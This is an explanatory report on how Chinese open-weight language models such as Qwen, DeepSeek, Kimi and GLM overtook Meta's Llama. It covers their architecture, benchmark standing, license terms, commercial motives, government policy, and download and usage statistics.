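# Chinese open-weight language models: how Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM overtook Llama

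## Open weights, and the releases that moved the lead from Llama to Chinese labs

An open-weight language model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that make it up, anyone can download. In 2024 the best-known were the Llama models from Meta, the American company that owns Facebook. By the end of 2025 Chinese companies had taken that place. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, and Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. As of early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is still Chinese, although American companies have returned to the field. The best closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, remain some months ahead.

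### What the holder of the weights can do

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. It writes by repeating that step, one token at a time. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in this computation. Training adjusts them until the predictions fit a very large body of text. After training, running the model requires only a file of weights and a modest amount of code.

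Customers of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, never see the weights. They send text to servers run by the developer or a partner, get text back and pay by the token. The developer can raise the price, retire the model or close their account. Someone with a copy of the weights can keep running the same model on their own machines, without sending text to anyone else. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, such as a hospital's notes, to improve it at a particular job. They can compress it, usually by storing each number with fewer bits, which loses some accuracy but lets the model fit on a smaller machine. If the license allows it, they can sell the result. The new model is called a derivative, and the original is its base model.

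In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so that the new model takes on some of its abilities. Because this requires only outputs, a developer can also distill a closed model, and American companies accuse Chinese labs of having done so. Developers don't need to distill open-weight models covertly. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 together with six small distilled versions built on Qwen and Llama base models.

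Chinese companies and newspapers usually call open-weight models "open source", and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights. For open-source AI, the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also requires the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Labs seldom provide that information. For Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), analysts checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe the definition requires, though Mozilla also points to a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code together. With the usual release, people can modify a model but can't see what it was trained on or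 rebuild it. "Open-weight" is therefore the more exact term, as Lambert and Brand (2026) note in *The ATOM Report*, their survey of who uses these models. They apply it to any downloadable weights, whatever the license.

### Five companies, and why their models are so large

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes Qwen, which has the broadest range of models of the five. The Qwen3 family has 66 models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, and in July 2026 Alibaba previewed a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, releases few models, most of them very large. Moonshot AI is a Beijing startup whose Kimi models have reached 2.8 trillion parameters. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Its GLM-4.5, from 2025, has 355 billion parameters. MiniMax, from Shanghai, released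 the weights of a 428-billion-parameter model in October 2026 and in December announced a model more than six times that size.

Models this big would be too expensive to run if every token had to pass through every weight. Nearly all of them avoid this with a design called mixture of experts. Many layers of such a model contain a large number of parallel blocks, the "experts", and a small component called a router. For each token, the router scores the experts, sends the token to the few that score highest and blends their outputs. The division of labour among the experts emerges in training rather than being assigned by subject. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them, or about 5.5%, for any one token.

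Using experts reduces the arithmetic R1 does for each token. A model performs roughly two operations per active weight per token, so R1 needs about 74 billion operations per token, while a model of the same size without experts would need 1.34 trillion. R1 still needs memory for all 671 billion weights, because the next token may go to different experts. At one byte per weight, that takes 671 gigabytes, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Compressing the weights to half a byte each reduces this to about 336 gigabytes, still far more than a home computer can hold.

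Anyone can download the largest Chinese models, but running one is very expensive for an individual. It is cheap per token for a company that serves thousands of people from the same hardware, and most people who use these models pay a hosting company by the token. Most downloads are of much smaller models, and those under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads in Lambert and Brand's data.

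### From Mistral to Qwen3

The first open-weight models to dominate after ChatGPT came from Mistral, a French startup, which released Mistral 7B in September 2023 and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture of experts, that December. Lambert and Brand find that these two models alone gave Europe the largest share of adoption in that period. Meta took over with Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Lambert and Brand attribute Meta's lead to Llama's license and its range of sizes, from 8 billion parameters, small enough for a good home graphics card, to 405 billion.

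Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. It got much less attention outside the field than later releases, but Lambert and Brand call it pivotal because it was when developers began in large numbers to choose Qwen over Llama and Mistral as the base for their own models. That December, DeepSeek V3 put a Chinese model ahead of every American open model on Arena, a public ranking based on people's blind votes between two models' answers.

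R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained it to reason, meaning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had sold such a model since the previous autumn but hid the steps. DeepSeek showed them, described its training method and released the weights under the MIT license, which permits almost any use. According to *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026), written by staff of Hugging Face, the American platform where most of these models appear, R1 mattered less for its strength than for making reasoning easy for other teams to download and adapt, and companies that had relied on closed models put R1 straight into production.

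*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely too strong. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* shows that four DeepSeek models, all versions of V3 and R1, were adopted more than any of Qwen's large models. People rarely set up hundreds of gigabytes of weights without a practical reason, though downloads don't measure the value of the work. R1's effect on other Chinese labs is easier to establish. Most of the industry had kept its models closed until then. Hugging Face counts no releases by the search company Baidu on its platform in 2024 and more than a hundred in 2025, and it describes Moonshot as making a similar shift to open releases.

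Meta responded with Llama 4 in April 2025, which disappointed people for several reasons. It did not win back the lead. In Lambert and Brand's series, the best Chinese open model stays ahead of the best American one from late 2024 onward. The launch also damaged trust, because Meta advertised a high Arena score from an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than from the weights it published. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and the published version later placed far lower. Meta also offered only large models. The smaller of the two, Scout, has 109 billion parameters, so hobbyists and university groups who had built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had no Llama 4 model small enough to replace it. Later that month, Alibaba released Qwen3 with half a dozen sizes that they could run. It is hard to say how much each problem mattered, but the lack of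 small models probably did the most lasting harm, since small models get most of the downloads. Interconnects reports that by the end of 2025 Meta was no longer updating or supporting Llama. The old models were still the most downloaded Western ones.

### From Kimi K2 to the end of 2026

After April 2025, the competition for the lead was mainly among Chinese labs. Moonshot's Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 both came out that July, and MiniMax M2 followed in October, which showed that DeepSeek was not an exception. OpenAI came close to regaining the lead for the United States in August with gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model in years, but it scored slightly below MiniMax M2 on the index that Interconnects uses. In November, the American startup Deep Cogito released a fine-tuned DeepSeek V3, which Hugging Face describes as the leading American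 open-weight model at the time.

Almost all the labs released new models in the first months of 2026. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) dates Kimi K2.5 to January 27, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 to February 12, and Qwen3.5 to February 15. The models also grew. According to a count cited by theCUBE Research, the largest Chinese open release in each of the first seven months of the year had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of those months.

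Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released on July 27, is at the top of that range. It accepts images as well as text and can take in about a million tokens at once. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that it ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Around the same time, Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 and promised to release its weights. In August it released a much smaller version, Qwen3.8-27B, which gathered likes on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model. Zhipu had meanwhile reached GLM-5.3. Cloutier and colleagues, though dismissive of R1, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

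Releases came just as often in the autumn. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, which has 552 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and names MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, as the top open model on October 20. It held that position for about two weeks. On November 4 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active. That is 3.7% of the total, a smaller fraction than in R1, but the model does nearly three times as much arithmetic per token as R1.

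MiniMax M4 is newer still, but it does not yet belong on the list because it is a closed model until MiniMax publishes the weights. MiniMax announced it at the start of December with 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. In the company's own comparison, it beats every open-weight model on 27 of 30 tests and loses the other three to Kimi K3.1 Pro. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a December 4 post on the Korean PyTorch forum, pointed out that MiniMax had published neither the weights nor the license, only a notice that the weights would follow.

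American companies have also returned to releasing open weights. Thinking Machines Lab released the 952-billion-parameter Inkling in the summer. The startup Reflection followed in the autumn with the 501-billion-parameter Beam, and Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1. Meta has also published an open model again, the 30-billion-parameter Muse-Glimmer, but not under the Llama name.

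### How good the models are

Chinese open models also overtook American ones in tests, which measure quality more directly than popularity does. Lambert and Brand compared the highest-rated open model from each region on Arena at each date. China's passed America's in December 2024 with DeepSeek V3, and the gap widened through January 2026. Arena is a narrow measure, mostly of how much people like a chatbot's answers, but the Artificial Analysis index, which combines standard test scores, shows the same crossing at about the same time. The Chinese lead is smaller on both than in downloads. Lambert and Brand find this unsurprising because people choosing an open model tend to pick the best one, so a slight edge in quality can bring a large edge in use.

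The gap between open and closed models is usually measured as the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Hugging Face's fall 2026 report puts it at two to five months on AI World's composite ranking, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Mozilla got about 4.4 months using a different measure, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

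The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time and counts only models the public could use.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
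| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

By December 3 the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days because a month had passed without a better open model. Ergo's lag was 177 days, so the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. In the older rows, Llama 3.1 was closer to the closed models of its day than R1 or Kimi K3 were to theirs. Chinese labs took the lead among open models, but these figures do not show them steadily catching up with closed ones. The true lag may also be longer because, as Raschka notes, closed labs may reach a score privately before they release anything.

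The gap also varies by task, which a single number of days doesn't show. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 70%. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 a task, while Fable 5 cost $13.41. The open models have more trouble with very long documents. Mozilla reports that when testers hid several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro retrieved 41%. The widest gap is in science. On Terminal-Bench-Science, according to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the other open models stayed below 10%.

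## License terms, and why the labs give their weights away

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but a large cloud company that wants to sell access to it needs a contract with Moonshot. Chinese labs' license terms have changed several times since 2023. Alibaba's first license was stricter than Meta's. During 2025 most of the leading Chinese labs moved to looser terms than Meta's, and in 2026 Moonshot and MiniMax began requiring large commercial users to negotiate.

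### MIT and Apache 2.0

The two permissive licenses that Chinese labs use most, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software. The MIT license lets anyone use, change and sell the work, provided that every copy carries the copyright notice and the license text, and it disclaims any warranty. Apache 2.0 allows the same things but has slightly more conditions. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the license, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. Neither license limits the size of the user or requires a product to show the model's name. A company that runs the model on its own servers and sends its customers only text isn't distributing copies, so it has almost no obligations under either license.

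The main legal difference between Apache 2.0 and the MIT license concerns patents. Copyright protects the files, but a patent can protect a method, such as the way a model routes tokens to experts. Under Apache 2.0, everyone who receives the weights also receives a license to any of the lab's patents that the release necessarily uses. They lose that license if they sue anyone claiming that the release infringes a patent. The MIT license doesn't mention patents. A court might read its permission to "use" and "sell" as covering them, but a cautious legal department would prefer an explicit grant. Neither license covers patents that belong to somebody else.

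### How the terms changed

When Alibaba released its first Qwen model in August 2023, Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023) required any company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users to request permission. Meta's limit for Llama was 700 million. Both companies also prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve another language model, which ruled out distillation. The Llama 2 license contained this ban, and so did Llama 3's, according to the line-by-line comparison *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024).

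In 2024 both companies replaced the ban with a requirement to give credit. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires any product that contains Llama to display "Built with Llama" somewhere, even if only in its documentation. Anyone who releases a model trained with Llama or its outputs must start the model's name with "Llama". Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) repeats these terms. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which covers Qwen2.5-72B, keeps the 100-million-user limit and requires "Built with Qwen" in the documentation of models trained with it. But Alibaba had already released most sizes of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0, and it did the same for the whole Qwen3 series in April 2025, according to the Qwen team's page.

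DeepSeek released the V3 weights under its own license (DeepSeek, 2023). The license sets no user limit and includes an explicit patent grant much like Apache's, but it forbids eleven uses. These include military use "in any way" and fully automated decision-making that harms a person's legal rights, so an insurer that let V3 reject claims with no human involved might well be in breach. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on their own users. The restrictions also apply to distilled models, because a model trained on V3's outputs counts as a derivative under the license.

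A month later DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, with none of these restrictions. "Distill & commercialize freely!" DeepSeek wrote in the announcement. It also allowed customers of its paid service to train their own models on the service's answers, a use that a license on the weights does not cover. Meta's conditions still apply to the small R1 versions that DeepSeek built on Llama, since DeepSeek cannot waive them.

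Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, lists Zhipu's July 2025 models, including GLM-4.5, as MIT-licensed. In April 2025, Willison had called Llama's license a growing liability for Meta because rivals now offered good models on simpler terms. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was the exception that July. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) adds a sentence to the standard text requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display "Kimi K2" on its user interface. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked whether this requirement covers a company that uses Kimi only to clean the data for its own model.

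MiniMax has been the least consistent. Its license for MiniMax-Text-01 was very close to Llama's, but lowered the limit to 100 million users and restored the ban on improving other models. MiniMax's *Non-Commercial License* (2026), for M2.7, forbids all commercial use without written authorization. After developers complained, MiniMax relaxed this for M3. Companies whose products earn up to $20 million a year need only send a one-time notice, while those earning more still need authorization.

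### A company with 120 million users

A hypothetical company has a writing app that has had 120 million monthly users since before any of these models came out. The company earns $60 million a year, or $5 million a month. It wants to run a model on its own servers and offer the result as a paid feature.

| Model | Released | License | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Qwen | August 2023 | Tongyi Qianwen | Get Alibaba's permission |
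| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | Tongyi Qianwen | Get Alibaba's permission |
| Most other Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 sizes | June and September 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Nothing users would see |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Qwen License | Get Alibaba's permission; credit Qwen if it fine-tunes the model |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Llama community license | Display "Built with Llama"; supply the license |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek License | Bind its users to the list of forbidden uses; supply the license |
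| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | MiniMax Model License | Get MiniMax's permission; display "Built with MiniMax AI" |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MIT | Nothing users would see |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Llama community license | Same as Llama 3.2 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Nothing users would see |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Modified MIT | Display "Kimi K2" in the app |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | MIT | Nothing users would see |
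| MiniMax M2.7 | 2026 | Non-commercial | Get written authorization; display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | MiniMax Community | Get written authorization; display "Built with MiniMax M3" |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 License | Display "Kimi K3" in the app |

Llama's license is less restrictive for the company than its reputation suggests. The company is far below Meta's limit of 700 million users, so it doesn't need Meta's permission, whereas Alibaba could have refused it the larger Qwen models until 2025. Meta also counts users only in the month before a version's release, so a company that passes the limit later keeps its rights to that version.

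For Kimi K3, the answer depends on what else the company sells. The license on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page defines "Model as a Service" as giving outsiders access to a model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data. Any company in that business must sign an agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in twelve months. The writing app doesn't fall under the definition. But if a sister company sold such access to any model, even an unrelated one, the company would need an agreement with Moonshot for the app too, because the group's $60 million exceeds the limit. Purely internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's own service or a certified partner. The company could therefore drop the "Kimi K3" label by paying Moonshot or a certified partner to run the model.

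### What the labs say, and how they earn money

The labs have said little about money. In a 2023 press release carried by Thailand4, Jingren Zhou, chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud division, spoke of "inclusive technologies", helping small businesses and the "collective wisdom" that openness would bring. DeepSeek's slogan for V3, as quoted in a forum thread titled *DeepSeek-R1*, was "Open-source spirit + Longtermism to inclusive AGI". These statements may well be sincere, but they don't explain how the labs pay for chips, and the explanations that exist are mostly outsiders' inferences.

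Reputation is the motive with the best evidence, because Moonshot has released both closed and open models. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, a post on a technology blog (not the Interconnects newsletter), recounts that the first Kimi model was closed and drew so little interest that the company decided to open the next ones. Attention can bring a startup investors long before it brings customers. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), Moonshot raised about $500 million by the end of 2025, and Zhipu and MiniMax announced plans to go public shortly after releasing their best open models. Nolan's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that in August DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion. It is impossible to separate the money that openness brought in from the money that came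 from good models and general enthusiasm for AI. Analysts usually cite recruitment as another motive, which is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured it.

Scarce chips are another reason. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and a lab has to divide what it has between training the next model and serving customers. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when K3 launched. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on their own hardware. On the day K3's weights came out, Willison found seven providers selling it through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. Under the K2 license, Moonshot had no claim to income from such sales. A chip shortage is a good reason to let other companies serve a model, but not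 to let them do it without paying the lab, and Moonshot stopped allowing that with K3.

Open weights also let a lab reach customers who won't send their documents to a Chinese company's servers. This surely helps adoption, and the lab gets feedback and becomes better known. But the lab earns even less money from these customers, because a bank that runs K3 internally owes Moonshot nothing.

Alibaba's position is different because its cloud business rents out computing power. It can gain from giving Qwen away if the people who build on it then rent Alibaba's servers, and Hugging Face describes the company's models, chips and cloud as parts of one strategy. Of all the commercial reasons, this one best fits how the firm earns money. However, Apache 2.0 weakens the incentive by letting customers run Qwen just as easily on Amazon's servers.

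Labs also release weights in response to their rivals. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports Stanford researchers' view that competition from capable free models pushed even Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, to release the weights of Ernie 4.5.

The Chinese state has encouraged open release, but DeepSeek's success seems more likely to have changed the labs' minds in 2025. The national AI plan of 2017 promoted open-source platforms, and the "AI+" initiative of August 2025 made wide adoption the main goal. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI, and that some provinces offered to halve cloud companies' electricity bills. Official support probably made open release safer and cheaper for the labs. But cheap electricity helps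 closed models just as much, and even after the 2017 plan, Moonshot started out closed and Baidu stayed closed for years.

### The argument of "Two Loops"

The most ambitious account of what China gains is in Luong's *Two Loops*, written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In the first loop, which is digital, free models attract developers who adapt and improve them, which gives other labs a better starting point. DeepSeek, for example, distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without paying for that model's initial training, and reported that the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini.

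The second loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. Cheap models make it easier to use AI there, the work produces data that nobody could collect from the web, and the data improves the next model. In one Guangdong factory, Luong reports, AI fed by high-definition cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Small models connect the two loops, since a model that inspects parts on a production line can be far less capable than frontier models. Luong concludes that American controls on advanced chips restrict the training of large models but barely affect this cycle. China could then gain a lasting advantage in industry even if its best models stay behind.

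The digital loop is easy to see in the releases, although its benefits don't stay in China. An improved Qwen on Hugging Face is as available to a company in Ohio as to one in Hangzhou, and downloaded weights don't send data back to the lab that made them. The physical loop is more speculative. One factory's savings don't show that its data improved anyone's model, and Luong quotes Zhipu's cofounder Tang Jie, who called China's good data "fragmented and scattered". The loop may not need Chinese models at all, since a factory in Guangdong could fine-tune a small Llama and keep the same data. If China has an advantage here, it comes mainly from having so many factories, and open weights from any country would help it use them. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or had to make do with it.

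### The partial retreat of 2026

Alibaba has for some time offered its largest models only through its own cloud. The largest model in the April 2025 Qwen3 release had 235 billion parameters, while the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max was never available for public download. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba has said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models. That would be a partial return to its 2023 terms, which required the largest users to ask for permission.

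Moonshot and MiniMax went further and changed the licenses of their best open models. Interconnected calls Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low" for cloud platforms, nearly all of which earn more. In practice, anyone who wants to resell K3 on a commercial scale has to make a deal with Moonshot, probably one that shares revenue. BestHub links MiniMax's stricter terms to the cheap coding subscriptions that Chinese cloud companies, including Alibaba, had begun to sell using other labs' open models. BestHub is weak evidence for MiniMax's motive, but the new terms are consistent with that explanation. Both licenses restrict companies that make money from a model without paying the lab that trained it, but leave researchers and hobbyists alone.

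Hugging Face found that more than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters still carry fairly permissive licenses that allow modification and commercial use, according to TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). That figure counts an obscure release the same as Kimi K3, so it is compatible with labs adopting stricter licenses for their top models, which cost the most to train and which other companies can earn the most by reselling.

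### What Beijing wants

The Chinese government could restrict access far more than any license does. TNW reports that Beijing has been weighing limits on overseas access to the country's best models. Shen's *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (July 2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy, who thought China might come to consider the strongest models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Such limits could affect only future models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

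Nine days after Shen's article, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers thought this meant Beijing had decided to keep the releases coming whatever the risk. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they misread it. The phrase about openness goes back to the 2017 plan, which predates the debate over open-weight language models. Xi also used it in the first of four points, and in the second he called for officials to "ensure security and controllability". Chinese policy routinely insists on both development and security, even where they conflict, and Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them for open-weight models.

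Webster's reading is more convincing, partly because it also explains the government's actions. Officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so they presumably found the risk acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the largest models need hardware worth millions of dollars. In Webster's view, a model that made serious cyberattacks on Chinese targets easier might change their minds, but apparently none had as of August 2026.

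## How downloads and derivatives are counted, and what the counts show

Labs can't see who runs the weights they release, so estimates of adoption rely on public data, chiefly downloads and published derivatives on Hugging Face and tokens sent through OpenRouter. Chinese open models lead American ones on all three measures. The size of the lead varies between counts, and most of the lead in downloads and derivatives comes from one company, Alibaba.

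### The ATOM Report

The ATOM Report, by Lambert and Brand, is the most carefully documented count. It covers about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, excluding image generators and embedding models (small models that search software uses to compare passages of text). Any request for a model's files counts as one download, whether a person clicks a link or a test program loads the same model for the hundredth time.

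Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand its download records for six large developers, covering November 2023 to July 10, 2025. They filtered out implausible spikes using the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of a model's daily figures. If a model gets between 10,000 and 14,000 downloads on the middle half of its days, the range is 4,000. With Lambert and Brand's multiplier of 2.5, the usual form of this test rejects any day above 24,000 (14,000 + 2.5 × 4,000). From August 2025, they add figures they collect themselves and do not filter.

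China passed the United States in downloads in late July 2025, just as the counts switched from filtered to unfiltered data. The switch probably didn't cause the crossing, since China had trailed by 80 million downloads in March and closed most of that gap while the data was still filtered. But the lead later grew, to 1.15 billion against 723 million by March 2026, in unfiltered data. Qwen passed Llama in the September 2025 figures, which run to the end of August, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million. Without Qwen, the Chinese total would be about 208 million, less than half of Llama's.

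Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by the tag in which uploaders name the base model. They count only derivatives with more than five downloads and a base model on their list. They ignore copies merely converted to GGUF or MLX, file formats for running models on personal computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. All Chinese models together had 70%, so Qwen made up nearly all of the Chinese share here too.

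The same data show Qwen in the lead as early as June 2024, three months before Qwen2.5 was released, but Lambert and Brand attribute that spike mostly to spam that got past the five-download filter.

### Why other counts give different numbers

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, also uses Hugging Face data. Among popular new models, Chinese ones received 44% of downloads and American ones 28%, according to The Decoder's report on the paper, *China wins the open model race*. Lambert and Brand's totals work out to 56% and 35%. Both pairs of figures give a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. The paper's shares are lower largely because it also counts models from individual users and international groups, which received 21% of downloads and which Lambert and Brand mostly don't track.

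Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% in its spring report. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the American share as 36.5% and the period as February 2025 to February 2026. This lead is much narrower, probably because of the age of the models counted. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), using the dashboard that accompanies Longpre and colleagues' paper, count downloads only in the first year after a model's release. A count without that limit includes many older American models that people still download.

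Download totals from different counts are hard to compare. Praas and colleagues find that Llama 3.1 and 3.2 had more than 500 million downloads in 2025 alone. Lambert and Brand record fewer than that for all Llama models since November 2023, presumably because they filter their data.

Qwen models had 2.045 billion downloads in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Hugging Face's summer report. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen is more than 3 billion. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, describes that figure as a cumulative total that includes other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. Fortune (2026) reports it as the total for the past six months.

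The download counts make Fortune's version more likely. Praas and colleagues count more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the smaller Qwen2.5 models. If 3 billion were the all-time total, subtracting those and the 2.045 billion would leave about 200 million for every other Qwen model before 2026 and for every other platform, which seems too few.

Counts of Qwen's derivatives vary even more. The summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448, which is 4.7 times Llama's total, and says 180 to 210 are added each day. The newest figure, from the fall report of November 30, is more than 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That increase is consistent with the daily rate. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, probably because it defines derivatives differently. In the spring, Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives, but more than 200,000 when it included every model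 with a Qwen tag.

### What downloads leave out

Downloads tend to overstate the use of small models and understate that of large ones. Software teams often test their code automatically after every change. If a team's tests download a fresh copy of Qwen3-0.6B fifty times a day, they add 1,500 downloads a month without anyone using the model. A bank that downloads DeepSeek-R1 once and serves it to 10,000 employees adds one download. Cloud companies also keep their own copies, so a customer can use a model there without adding a download.

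Models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history where the model's size is known, and models over 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which cites the summer report. Many of these small models aren't language models in Lambert and Brand's sense. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, three quarters as many as all Qwen models combined. It has one "like" for roughly every 300,000 of those downloads, while Kimi K3 has one for every 60.

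However, automated tests can't explain all of Qwen's lead. People mostly use the GGUF format to run models on their own machines, and Qwen's GGUF versions get about 39.6 million downloads a month. That is nearly twice as many as those of Google's open Gemma models and more than five times as many as Llama's.

Qwen's lead is strongest among small models. In Lambert and Brand's data, it has 44% of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models matched the combined downloads of Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI. DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads. By late May, DeepSeek's R1 had 24.8 million downloads and Alibaba's largest open Qwen3.5 model had 3.8 million. A Qwen3 model with 2 billion parameters had 206.8 million.

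Models above 70 billion parameters account for 88% of Moonshot's downloads and nearly all of MiniMax's. Interconnects described the adoption of such newcomers at the end of 2025 as looking like "a rounding error". That description fits their downloads but may be quite wrong about their use.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

Token counts come closer to measuring use, because a model that nobody runs processes no tokens. In Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data, the Chinese share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek alone had 75.6% in June 2025. By January its share had fallen to 31.1%, and Xiaomi, which had released its model only in December, had 27.2%.

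These shares cover only the ten most used open models each month. If Alibaba had eight models just below tenth place, its recorded share would be zero, however many tokens they handled together. The limit therefore understates the use of a lab like Alibaba, whose users are spread over dozens of models, and favours one like DeepSeek. Llama's share of zero in August 2025, down from 37.4% that January, means only that no Llama model made the top ten.

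More recent figures include closed models. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111.16 trillion, and the three American ones handled 19.21 trillion. Chinese models therefore had at least 53% of all traffic, and possibly much more, because 38% went to models outside the top nine. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 alone handled 65 trillion. In the same week a year earlier, the total was 7.18 trillion and MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine.

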